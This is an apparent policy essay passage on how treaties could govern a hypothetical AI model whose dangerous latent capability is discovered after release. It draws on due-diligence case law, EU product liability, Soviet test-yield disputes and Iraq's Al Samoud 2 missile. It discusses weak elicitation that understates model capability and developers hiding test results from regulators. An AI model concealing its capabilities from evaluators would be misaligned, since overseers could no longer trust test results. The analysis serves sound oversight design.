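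The attacker's share of the blame would not normally reduce the State's liability, because international practice does not generally reduce reparation when the harm has a second cause. Crawford cites the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, where militant students and the Iranian authorities' failure to protect the embassy both contributed to the harm. But an injured State that ignored a public warning about M and left its own systems exposed could lose compensation for damage it might reasonably have avoided.

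### Jurisdiction over an earlier release

The difference between completed and continuing acts may also decide whether a tribunal can hear the case. Suppose M's home State has accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction only for facts after 1 January 2029. The tribunal cannot rule on the release on 1 June 2028 if it was a completed breach, but if keeping a hosted M available was a continuing breach, the tribunal can rule on the part after that date, as the European Court did in Loizidou.

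A claimant would probably fail if it argued that the dispute really began in March 2029, when researchers published the 61% result. The judgment in Blečić's case quotes an International Court of Justice decision about a painting that Czechoslovakia confiscated from a Liechtenstein prince in 1945. German courts refused to return it in the 1990s, and Liechtenstein sued Germany under a treaty that excluded disputes about facts from before 1980. The International Court accepted that the German rulings had triggered the dispute but found that its real cause was the confiscation and a post-war settlement. Similarly, the March 2029 result may trigger the dispute over M, but the cause is still the release. The tribunal may use a later discovery as evidence, but the discovery does not give it jurisdiction over an earlier act.

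States that join late face a similar limit. Belgium became a party to the Convention against Torture in 1999, and the International Court of Justice held that it could ask for a ruling on Senegal's compliance from that date. Because Belgium complained only about conduct from 2000 onwards, the Court did not have to decide whether Belgium could also have complained about conduct before it joined. A State that joined M's agreement in January 2029 could therefore demand an end to a continuing breach. It would not need to show special injury, since the Court held that every party to the Convention against Torture has an interest in compliance. Its claim over a release completed in June 2028, before it joined, would be much less secure.

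## The 2025 climate opinion: what a State could have known

Suppose again that M exceeded a latent-capability limit at release, but that each party owed only due diligence and did not guarantee the outcome. The tribunal then has to decide what the State knew or should have known, and from what date.

The International Court of Justice discussed knowledge and care at length in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 (reproduced in United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The UN General Assembly had asked what obligations States have to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences States face if they have caused significant harm.

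In *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*, Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025) consider it misleading to call advisory opinions non-binding, as people often do, because the Court was describing law that already binds States. For M the opinion is only an analogy, since it mostly concerns environmental law. But the Court based its account of due diligence partly on earlier rulings about genocide and seabed mining, so the reasoning isn't specific to climate.

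### What due diligence requires

The Court described due diligence as a standard that depends on a State's circumstances and may become more demanding as scientific or technological knowledge grows. States must actively look for the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. The Court also expects them to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, though cost matters. A State that lacks the resources to obtain the science or act on it may have an excuse, but limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

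An essay that Hunter and colleagues reprint stresses that the standard is objective and consists of specific elements. A government's sincere belief that it did enough would therefore be no defence. Several of the elements translate fairly directly into questions about M:

| Element in the climate opinion | What a tribunal could ask about M |
|---|---|
| Seek out the relevant science | Did the State find out which elicitation methods testers were using by June 2028? |
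| Use readily available technology | Did it require affordable methods, such as a larger token budget? |
| Take account of current international standards, binding or not | Did the tests match what expert bodies recommended at the time? |
| Assess significant activities individually | Did anyone test M itself, or did the State rely on tests of an earlier model? |
| Enforce the rules with vigilance | Did officials check the company's test report or just file it? |

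For the climate, the Court called the standard "stringent". A claimant could argue for the same standard for M, because the Court requires more care as harm becomes more probable or more serious, and help with a biological weapon would be very serious even if unlikely. However, the Court relied on decades of work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which left no dispute about the risk. Experts agree much less about what AI test scores show. A tribunal might still demand a high level of care from M's home State, but a better reason than the climate opinion would be that the parties thought the danger grave enough to ban such releases.

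### Precaution

The Court relied on the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It also quoted the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held in 2011 that a State fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

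This poses a problem for M's home State, because by 2028 every regulator should know that a test score is only a lower bound. But if that general knowledge counts as a plausible indication, every release is careless, and the due diligence obligation becomes in effect a guarantee.

The words "cost-effective" help to avoid that result. Running M with a larger token budget would probably be cost-effective. Offering M as a hosted model for six months before publishing the weights might be too, because it would give outside researchers time to find better methods while the company could still withdraw the model. Holding M back until nobody could ever improve its score would not be cost-effective, because no one can tell when that point has come.

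The reference to irreversible damage also justifies more caution with open weights. A State that allows the same 12-point margin for open-weight and other releases has probably not considered the difference between them.

### The date the Court left open

The Court did not decide when States' climate obligations began or when States breached them. It held that both questions belong in cases about particular States. The answers may depend on when a customary rule formed and when scientists understood enough about climate change.

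The date matters greatly because about 58% of human greenhouse gas emissions since industrialisation occurred before 1990. Völkerrechtsblog's *Timing the Environment in International Law* (2025) reports that large emitters including the United States, France and Russia argued for a period starting with the 1992 climate convention. Verfassungsblog, another law blog, reports that the African Union and more than 45 African States took part and stressed responsibility for historical emissions.

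Some judges went further than the Court. Foster, in *What the Court has left for Later, including Liability*, reports that Judge Nolte placed the start in the second half of the 1980s, when States generally came to recognise the risks. Judge Yusuf called the Court's approach "excessively formalistic" and wrote that old emissions are a continuing contribution because they still affect the climate. According to the European Society of International Law's *In a general manner*, he also complained that the Court had in effect rewritten the question. But Columbia Law School's *The Evasion of Historical Responsibility* (2025) notes that Yusuf, too, seems to date knowledge of the harm to the 1980s, which would arguably limit reparations to roughly the last 40 years. The same article argues that the law may have to change if it cannot remedy older harm.

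A Völkerrechtsblog article looks for hints about when States' legal duties began in the background histories that three courts gave in their climate opinions. The International Court of Justice began its account in 1968, the law of the sea tribunal in 1988 and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 1750. These dates are weak evidence, since a court can mention a 1968 General Assembly resolution without holding that States had any legal duty that year. The article is more convincing when it observes that the International Court of Justice never discussed intertemporal law, although several States had raised it, and that later courts will have to work out which duties followed from what people knew at each date.

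Subhiksha (2025) argues that the Court confused the period in which a duty applied with the moment a State broke it, and that it could have settled the first because only the second requires evidence about a particular State. This is partly right, since the Court dated the right to self-determination in the Chagos opinion. But in that case the General Assembly had asked about a specific event, the decolonisation of Mauritius in 1968, and the climate request named none. The two issues are also hard to separate under a due diligence obligation, because a State with a large research programme could have known of the danger before a State without one.

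Subhiksha suggests that the precautionary principle might extend liability into years when the science was still uncertain. But States declared that principle in 1992, so judging emissions from the 1960s by it might break the Island of Palmas rule, unless some earlier form of the principle already bound them.

Foster expects a future court to hold that States' duties began when they "had or should have had" sufficient knowledge. Harm from earlier emissions might then fall under separate rules on liability without fault. Foster also asks whether the duty to prevent harm and the duty to co-operate begin on the same date.

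M's case is simpler because the agreement has bound the State since 1 January 2028, so the only open question is the date of knowledge. But Foster's last question applies to M too. An unconfirmed report that M exceeds the limit might be enough to require a State to consult other governments but not to close the service.

### Two rulings that date the duty

The Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion concerned States that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. Like M's home State, these States have to supervise private companies whose conduct is not their own. The Chamber held that measures which are careful enough at one time may later cease to be, for instance because of new scientific or technological knowledge. The State's duty therefore becomes stricter from the time of the discovery, but measures that were adequate in June 2028 do not become careless in retrospect.

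In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide claim against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a State learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. The Court found that Serbia had breached this duty over the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and they did nothing to restrain the Bosnian Serb forces, over whom they had influence.

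Suppose M's home State required no tests, and then proves that the best tests of June 2028 would have given only 38%. In the genocide case, the Court considered it irrelevant whether a State could show that its best efforts would have failed. By analogy, M's home State would still be in breach, because an over-limit model was released and the State had not done what it reasonably could to prevent it. But it would probably not owe compensation. The Court awarded Bosnia none for the failure to prevent, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. A tribunal might also hesitate to apply a rule made for genocide to a limit on AI test scores.

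### The release on 1 June 2028

The 61% result of March 2029 proves that M was over the limit at release. To prove a lack of care, a claimant also needs evidence of what the State could have known before 1 June 2028.

The company's test records may show what the State could have known. The UK AI Security Institute published its findings on token budgets in 2026. If M's score was still rising when the token budget ran out, a regulator in 2028 should therefore have asked for a longer run. If the score had levelled off and the new method depended on an idea nobody had thought of by then, the State has a good defence.

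Warnings matter as well. If an outside researcher told the ministry in April 2028 that an unpublished technique had added 20 points to a similar model's score, a margin of 12 points was plainly too small. The State should at least have had M tested with the technique before release. A general remark at a conference that models may have hidden abilities would count for much less.

The case is harder if the company got 55% from M in May 2028 and hid the result. The company's knowledge, like its conduct, is not automatically attributed to the State. The State would be at fault only if proper supervision would have uncovered the result, for example through an inspection of the company's test logs or a legal duty to report every score above a certain level.

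Hindsight will distort any of these inquiries, because a method tends to look obvious to people who already know it. The tribunal could ask testers unfamiliar with the 2029 method to examine M with only the tools and budget of June 2028. If most of them got above 50%, the company's testers should have done so too. Such testers may be hard to find by 2030, in which case records of what other laboratories were trying on similar models in early 2028 would be better evidence.

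### After 1 March 2029

Once researchers publish the 61% result, the State knows of the problem or should soon learn of it. On the reasoning of the genocide judgment, a serious risk is enough to require action, so the State cannot wait for certainty. One unreplicated result may not justify closing a popular service the same day, but the State should have the result checked at once and consider temporary limits in the meantime.

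The new knowledge creates a new duty for M only if the treaty covers models that *remain available*. If it does, a State that then fails to take reasonable care is in breach from spring 2029 until it acts. If the treaty bans only *release*, the knowledge affects only how the State has other models tested.

A claimant could also rely on general international law. In its climate opinion, the Court repeated a rule from its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment that a State may not "knowingly" let others use its territory for acts contrary to other States' rights. If attackers were using M hosted on servers in the home State, that rule could require that State to act even if the treaty bans only release. But the March 2029 result shows only that M has the ability. The State would also have to know that someone was misusing it, or was about to.

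The measures available to the State differ sharply between the two kinds of model:

| Purpose | Hosted M | Open-weight M |
|---|---|---|
| Check the result | Have independent testers repeat it on the original weights | The same, using any genuine copy |
| Limit what users can do | Order the company to cap token budgets, remove tools or block certain tasks | Little can be done about existing copies |
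| Limit access | Restrict M to approved users or suspend the service | Order the company to remove its files and ask other sites to do the same |
| Reduce harm | Have the company search its usage records for signs of attacks | Warn likely targets and help them fix weaknesses that M could find |
| Prevent a repetition | Require the new method in tests of later models | The same |

Due diligence does not require the impossible, so a State that has taken the measures in the right-hand column may have fulfilled its duty even though M is still in circulation.

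The State should also tell other governments, since the Court treats notification and the sharing of knowledge as part of due diligence in some circumstances. But it need not publish everything. Foster's *Science and the Precautionary Principle* draws attention to the Court's warning that States must use technologies that carry risks of their own with "prudence and caution". The Court was discussing ways of preventing climate harm, but similar caution seems sensible here, because instructions for getting 61% from M could help an attacker as much as a tester, particularly if the weights are public.

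If the State took proper care in June 2028 and acts promptly in March 2029, it has breached no obligation and owes no reparation, even though M was above the limit throughout. The position is similar if the State granted M a licence. The Court noted that ending a wrongful act may require a State to revoke an administrative measure. But a licence granted with proper care in 2028 was not wrongful, so revoking it in 2029 would fulfil the State's current duty without admitting an earlier breach.

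### Does this reward weak testing?

One objection is that a State that does little testing can later plead ignorance, and its developers save money and release their models sooner. A State that pays for thorough tests may find a score above the limit and have to block a profitable product.

A State is legally responsible for what it should have known. The Court requires States to seek out the science, so a government cannot rely on ignorance of something that a reasonable test could have shown. A treaty can go further by making testing a separate obligation. The Court distinguishes the procedural steps that due diligence requires, such as assessing risks, from the substantive measures, and a State can be held responsible for each separately. Under such a treaty, a State that skipped a mandatory test would be in breach even if the model turned out to be well under the limit.

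This answers most of the objection in principle, but proof would still be difficult because weak testing produces few records. A claimant would have to reconstruct what a proper test would have found in June 2028, perhaps after the company has deleted the weights.

One solution is to reverse the burden of proof. The Court did something similar for States outside the climate treaties, which must show that their policies meet their customary obligations. Under an AI agreement, a State that followed an agreed testing procedure could be presumed to have taken care, while a State that chose its own procedure would have to show that the procedure was as good as the agreed one. The agreement should also require developers to keep test logs and the original weights for some years.

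The objection still has some force where the whole field tests models poorly. If no laboratory tests thoroughly, a regulator can learn everything that testers know and still miss what M can do. A tribunal could partly correct for this by judging a State against the best available science rather than average practice, but the tribunal can't hold it to a method that nobody has invented. Governments would have a reason not to fund research into better elicitation, because each new method makes their duties stricter. The parties could counter this by agreeing to fund such research jointly.

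### The scientific-knowledge defence in EU product law

EU product liability law deals with a similar problem between companies and the people their products injure. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but under the "development risk defence" the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

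If M injured someone in the EU, a court could not simply treat the 61% score as a defect, because the legal test is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the hidden ability did make M defective, the company would have to show that the ability was undiscoverable.

That is harder than showing reasonable care. The directive's preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, and what the particular company knew is irrelevant. If the March 2029 method combined published techniques in an unusual way, competent testers might reasonably have missed it, and M's home State would then have a defence under a due diligence obligation. The company might still be liable, because the knowledge was accessible. The manufacturer also bears the burden of proof from the start, so poor test records weaken its case rather than the claimant's.

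The directive also differs on timing. Knowledge counts if it was available when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Software can remain under the manufacturer's control after sale, for example if the manufacturer supplies updates. A hosted M stays on the company's servers, so if M injured someone in April 2029, the company could hardly rely on what was unknown in June 2028. If M is open-weight, the company can better argue that its control ended when users downloaded their copies. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that publishes weights to promote its business may not qualify for that exception.

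EU countries may keep existing national rules that exclude the defence and make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They may also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of product, if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces. An AI treaty could offer a similar choice, with due diligence as the general rule and a guarantee for releases that States cannot reverse, especially releases of open weights.

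## Two weapons limits with disputed measurements: Soviet nuclear tests and Iraq's Al Samoud 2

So far M's home State has accepted the 61% score and argued about its legal effect. It could also dispute the measurement. Arms control offers two well-documented disputes of this kind. In the first, the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, and better measurement weakened the accusation. In the second, UN inspectors concluded in 2003 that an Iraqi missile could fly further than the 150 kilometres the Security Council allowed, and ordered Iraq to destroy it.

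### A limit without a treaty in force

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to apply from the end of March 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each government separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit until ratification.

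Before 1990, then, a test of 170 kilotons could not breach the treaty itself. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, relied on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which bars a State that has signed a treaty from defeating its object and purpose before ratification, unless the State has made clear that it will not join. This duty is less strict than the limit. A series of 500-kiloton tests would have defeated the treaty's purpose, but it is hard to say the same of a single 160-kiloton test.

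The announcements of 1976 were probably a firmer basis. In 1974 the International Court of Justice had held that France's public statements about ending its atmospheric tests were legally binding. Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, compares the arrangement to provisional application, in which States apply a treaty before it enters into force. Ifft was deputy head of the American delegation that negotiated the treaty.

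In the early-release variant, M's home State might also have breached its interim duty under Article 18 by allowing the company to release M in 2027, if the State had already signed the agreement by then. The claim would be stronger for open weights, because a rush of open-weight releases before 2028 could leave the agreement with little to protect. Allowing one hosted model would hardly defeat the agreement's purpose, because the State could still withdraw the model on 1 January 2028.

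The delay also made the limit harder to monitor. Only after ratification did the treaty's protocol require each side to disclose the geology of its test sites and the yields of some explosions, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. The US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that American seismologists could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Both governments therefore observed the limit for 14 years without the data that, according to Ifft, everyone considered essential for checking it.

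### From ground tremors to kilotons

American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet explosion from the waves it sent through the Earth. They measured the waves at distant stations, corrected for distance and calculated a magnitude, m, on a logarithmic scale. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, Y, with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log Y

Finding a and b requires explosions of known yield. The American formula was based on US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, so applying it to Soviet tests assumed that they had taken place in similar ground.

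They had not. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, by 0.3 to 0.4 units according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives a formula for the Kazakh site, in rounded figures:

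m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

For 150 kilotons, log Y is about 2.18, so m is about 6.2. If an analyst applies a Nevada formula whose constant is 0.35 lower, solving 6.2 = 4.13 + 0.79 log Y gives about 415 kilotons, 2.8 times the true figure.

By the 1980s neither side in the argument ignored the difference between the sites. The US government subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, and over about ten years it raised that correction several times on the advice of scientific panels. What critics disputed was whether it had raised it enough. The government classified the constants in its formula, so outsiders could not calculate the exact gap between the official estimates and their own. But the formula above indicates how much a small disagreement mattered. If the true difference is 0.35, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan gives these estimates:

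| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 415 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 175 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 130 kilotons |

Using 0.3 of a unit instead of 0.4 puts the same explosion on the other side of the limit. Sykes puts the overall difference higher, at 0.4 to 0.5, because the Americans tested mostly in softer rock than the Soviets did. According to Ifft, British seismologists allowed more fully for geology than the Americans and estimated lower yields for Soviet tests. These "yield wars" went on for years before the Americans accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

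In an AI treaty, the equivalent would be setting the limit using one list of tasks and scoring a model on another, as with GPT-5's two scores.

### A "likely" violation

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. Two arguments supported the charge. The largest Soviet tests had produced magnitudes well above those of 150-kiloton American tests, and the biggest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown markedly in the late 1970s, as if the Soviets had first kept to the limit and then exceeded it.

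Several seismologists had already rejected the first argument. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, calibrated the formula for the deeper waves using waves that travel near the surface and so largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, wrote that failure to account for the differences between the two sites had led to "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating".

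The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in 1988. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten might have had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many measured above the limit. Some high readings are inevitable if States test close to the limit, because about half of explosions at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly more. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. At that accuracy, 20 explosions of exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more.

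The study also answered the second argument. The Soviets may simply have moved their larger tests from their Arctic site to Kazakhstan, and a government that had been cheating in Kazakhstan would hardly have offered to let Americans calibrate the test site there.

These sources are less independent than they look. Sykes was a scientific member of the American delegation in 1974, sat on the study's advisory panel and supplied some of its yield calculations, and Evernden took part in its workshops. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet Union, also found in its own statistical work that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

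Later evidence supported them. In September 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at the test site, using a cable in a nearby hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed. Sykes cites press figures of 115 kilotons for the American measurement and 122 for the Soviet one, both consistent with the seismic formula. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some tests from before 1973, which also closely matched a formula that Sykes had derived without them.

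Sykes then combined two types of wave to estimate that five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons, and considered all five consistent with compliance. Only one explosion at the site, measured at 193 kilotons, was clearly over 150, and it took place in July 1973, a year before the signing.

Better science removed the grounds for calling a Soviet violation "likely", but it didn't prove that the Soviet Union complied. Sykes acknowledges that the method cannot determine whether a test exceeded the limit by 10% or less. It gave 154 kilotons for a 1972 explosion that the Soviets later put at 165. Ifft knows of no evidence that settles whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit, and adds that the Americans may have exceeded it by accident.

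This history is a reason not to treat the newest measurement of M as final. But while a better formula can move a seismic estimate up or down, a model that has completed a task was able to do it, even if it later fails. M's result can fall only if something was wrong with the test, such as cheating, faulty scoring or the wrong weights. M's home State should therefore look for such faults in the runs behind the 61%, because getting 38% again on the company's old tests would not refute that result.

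### Errors that a cheat can use

Officials often treated the uncertainty in the seismic estimates as room for cheating. In 1987 the Defense Department told Senate committees that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance of two such explosions both measuring that low was about one in 1,600. Random error is as likely to make a test look bigger as smaller, so a State cannot plan to benefit from it.

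Systematic error is more dangerous, because it acts in the same direction every time. If the Soviets had known that the American formula always understated their yields, they could have exceeded the limit by that margin in every test. The study therefore recommended calibrating the test sites with explosions of known yield.

Weak elicitation is a systematic error too, and it always makes a model look less able than it is. The company also knows better than anyone else how hard its testers tried. A treaty can therefore allow for random variation in scores, but making the same allowance for weak elicitation would reward companies for testing badly. Calibration explosions have no simple equivalent for AI, because nobody can build a frontier model with a known true score, and password-locked models are only a partial substitute.

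The required accuracy also changed during the dispute. In 1974 American officials considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough to verify the treaty. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy of its preferred on-site cable method. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that officials had chosen the standard to fit the instrument, and estimated that seismic methods could do equally well once both sides had calibrated the Kazakh site. New protocols in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Soviets used this right twice before American testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never used it because Soviet testing had already stopped.

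An AI agreement could avoid part of this argument by specifying how certain a tribunal must be before it finds a breach. Otherwise, a government that wants to make an accusation, or to avoid ratifying, can always claim that the accuracy of the latest method is the minimum required.

### One or two slight breaches a year

Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so a bomb designed for 150 kilotons might produce more. In spring 1974 Soviet negotiators suggested an understanding about such mistakes, which the two sides discussed that autumn and again in 1976. In the text, which FAS reproduces, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part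 of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

The understanding covers a bomb that exceeded 150 kilotons, but it offers no way to resolve a disagreement about whether one did, which was the dispute that arose. Even if Sykes's five highest estimates were exactly right, five excesses of at most 13% in 12 years would probably have been within the allowance, yet the understanding did not prevent the 1987 charge.

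In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé (1976) told the White House that the version the American ambassador had obtained orally in October 1974 was "too loose". He had learned of it only two months before writing. He warned of serious difficulties in monitoring compliance and of criticism in the Senate, and recommended tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them.

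Iklé had a point, because the text sent to the Senate in July 1976 still gave no figure for "slight" and named nobody to decide whether a breach was unintended. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a related danger that a State might deliberately exceed the limit once or twice and then claim it was an accident. It advised negotiators to choose a threshold at which a small excess would not be especially valuable.

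Leaving "slight" undefined also had an advantage. If the parties had defined it as anything up to 165 kilotons, designers might have treated 165 as the real limit. Sykes found that many Soviet tests clustered near 138 kilotons, and American tests showed a similar peak somewhat below 150, so both sides were already testing about as close to the limit as they dared. A State that does not know how large an excess its rival will forgive has a reason to leave a margin. But the same uncertainty makes a breach harder to prove, and a defined figure would have been more useful to a State accused on the basis of one contested number.

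### A tolerance clause for Model M

A similar clause would matter most if M's agreement combined a latent-capability limit with a guarantee by each State. M's home State would then be in breach from the day of release, however careful it had been. The clause would need to do more than the 1974 understanding, because an explosion is over in an instant, whereas a model above the limit may stay in use for years. It could read:

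> A later finding that a model released under a party's jurisdiction scores above 50% does not put that party in violation of this agreement if:
>
> 1. the highest score known when the party notifies the others is no more than 55%;
> 2. before release, the developer ran the agreed tests and reported every result to the party;
> 3. the party notifies the other parties within 14 days of learning of the score;
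> 4. the party ends the developer's supply of the model within 30 days of that notice; and
> 5. the party has relied on this clause for no more than one other model in the previous two years.

M's 61% fails the first condition. As a proportion of the limit, it is equivalent to a nuclear test of 183 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment compared small excesses to a radar reading of 58.7 miles per hour where the speed limit is 55, for which police don't issue a ticket. It thought a violation could be judged likely only at a measured yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons. By that standard, M is a borderline case for a likely violation, and its excess is well outside "slight". The comparison is only rough, because a percentage point on a model's test does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger.

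Suppose instead that the researchers had got 54% in March 2029. The clause would then protect the State if it met the other conditions, but someone else might get 61% from the same weights a year later. The first condition therefore refers to the highest score known at the time of the notice. A State that has reported the problem and withdrawn the model has little left to correct, and it would have less reason to report if a later score could remove its protection. States would still have an incentive to stop testing at 54%, so the agreement should let any other party test the weights.

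The fourth condition achieves little for open-weight models, so the parties could exclude them from the clause. The parties could also keep a duty to compensate victims even where the clause applies, since the slightness of the breach does not reduce the harm to someone injured by M.

Random variation needs a separate and smaller margin. If M's true success rate on 100 tasks were exactly 50%, M would score 61% or more only about 2% of the time with a single attempt at each task. Testers can also run M again, whereas they can't repeat an explosion. Ten attempts at each task would reduce the random variation to about a third of its single-attempt size.

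### The Al Samoud 2

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 prohibited Iraq from possessing ballistic missiles with a range greater than 150 kilometres, but Iraq could keep and develop shorter-range missiles. UN inspectors left the country in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. While they were away, Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fuelled missile that used the engine of an old anti-aircraft missile, the SA-2.

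Iraq itself provided the first evidence against the missile. *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities*, by UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body of the time, records that Iraq declared several test flights over the limit. *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles*, an Associated Press report (Hanely, 2003), states that 13 of 40 flights exceeded the 150-kilometre limit by no more than 20 miles (32 kilometres). The inspectors asked Iraq to stop the test flights until they had completed a technical review.

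UNMOVIC convened a panel of outside experts in New York in February 2003. Within days, UNMOVIC's chairman told the Security Council that the experts had unanimously concluded, from data Iraq had supplied, that both declared variants of the missile "were capable of exceeding 150 kilometres in range" (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). The resolution therefore prohibited the missile. The experts asked for more data on a second missile, the Al Fatah, instead of ruling against it, but the inspectors left Iraq before they could obtain the data.

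Blix (2003), in *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*, told the Iraqi government that China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States had nominated the panel's experts. Russia also nominated an expert, who could not attend. The panel considered four computer simulations, which experts from four countries had run separately on Iraq's data. These were better evidence than a single calculation. Any error in Iraq's data would have affected all four, but Iraq was unlikely to have exaggerated the range.

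Iraq replied that the missiles had flown too far because they were light, and that they would stay within the limit with full warheads and guidance systems. Aaron Karp, a specialist in missile proliferation, told Hanely that the Iraqis "have a point". Victor Mizin, a former inspector, called the violation undramatic and saw the ban as more of a political move.

The physics behind the objection was sound, but the rule already covered it. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) explains that the monitoring plan, which the Security Council approved later in 1991, extended the ban to any delivery system capable of more than 150 kilometres "regardless of payload". Iraq could have lightened the warhead at any time. Under that wording, the 13 flights that exceeded the limit counted against the missile even though the other 27 stayed within it.

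### What "capable" covered

The Iraqi rule was a latent-capability limit because it depended on what the missile could do in its most favourable configuration. If M's home State argued that most users get only 38% from M, it would fail for the same reason as Iraq. It would have a better argument than Iraq if the method of getting more from M was unknown at release, because a lighter payload was an obvious way to increase a missile's range. But under a latent-capability limit, not knowing the method does not affect whether M was over the threshold.

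The inspectors kept the rule workable by judging the missile as Iraq had designed it. UNMOVIC described several ways Iraq might have extended the range further, such as mounting two engines side by side, enlarging the fuel tanks or adding a booster stage. Inspectors looked for such projects and found no direct evidence of any, though some information about boosters would have justified closer investigation. The ruling did not depend on these possibilities, because the existing design was "inherently capable" of exceeding the limit. A treaty on AI could draw a similar line by counting better prompts and larger token budgets, which are like a lighter payload, but excluding extensive retraining, which is more like adding a booster stage.

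UNMOVIC also acknowledges that missiles close to the limit are hard to judge. Inspectors needed no expert panel to assess Iraq's older Scud missiles, which had a range of about 300 kilometres. Near the 150-kilometre limit, test flight results may depend on conditions on the day, so the inspectors needed expert judgement. They could not rely on range alone for missiles still in development, because engineers could later change the fuel load, payload or engine cut-off time.

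They therefore added rules that anyone could check with a tape measure. One limited the diameter of a liquid-fuelled missile's body to 600 millimetres, and the Al Samoud 2 measured 760. Iraq never formally accepted this rule but followed it while inspectors were in the country. A limit on training compute would similarly give AI inspectors something to act on while experts argue about capability.

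In the letter, Blix ordered Iraq to present the missiles for destruction, along with their warheads, engines, launching equipment, software and design documents, with destruction to begin by 1 March 2003. Iraq had accepted the order, according to a United Nations (2003) press release of 7 March. The destruction was still incomplete on 17 March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

### A past explosion or an existing missile?

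UNMOVIC could order the Al Samoud 2 destroyed because the missile existed and could do what the resolution prohibited. It did not have to decide whether Iraq had first broken the rules when engineers widened the missile, when a test flight first passed 150 kilometres or when the factory began production. A Soviet nuclear test of 1979, by contrast, could not be undone. The only questions left were how large the explosion had been and whether the Soviet Union was responsible if it had exceeded the limit.

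A released model has features of both:

| | Soviet explosion | Al Samoud 2 | Hosted M | Open-weight M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts measure it again? | No, they can only re-analyse old records | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps the weights | Yes |
| Can the State still remove it? | No | Yes | Yes | Only the developer's copies |

Hosted M is mostly like the missile. If the agreement covers models in service, the other parties can demand its withdrawal in March 2029 and settle the date of the breach later, much as a tribunal can order a State to cease a continuing breach before deciding what the State owes. Many governments might be content with that, because they want the model offline and the home State may agree more readily if it does not have to admit that it broke the treaty in June 2028.

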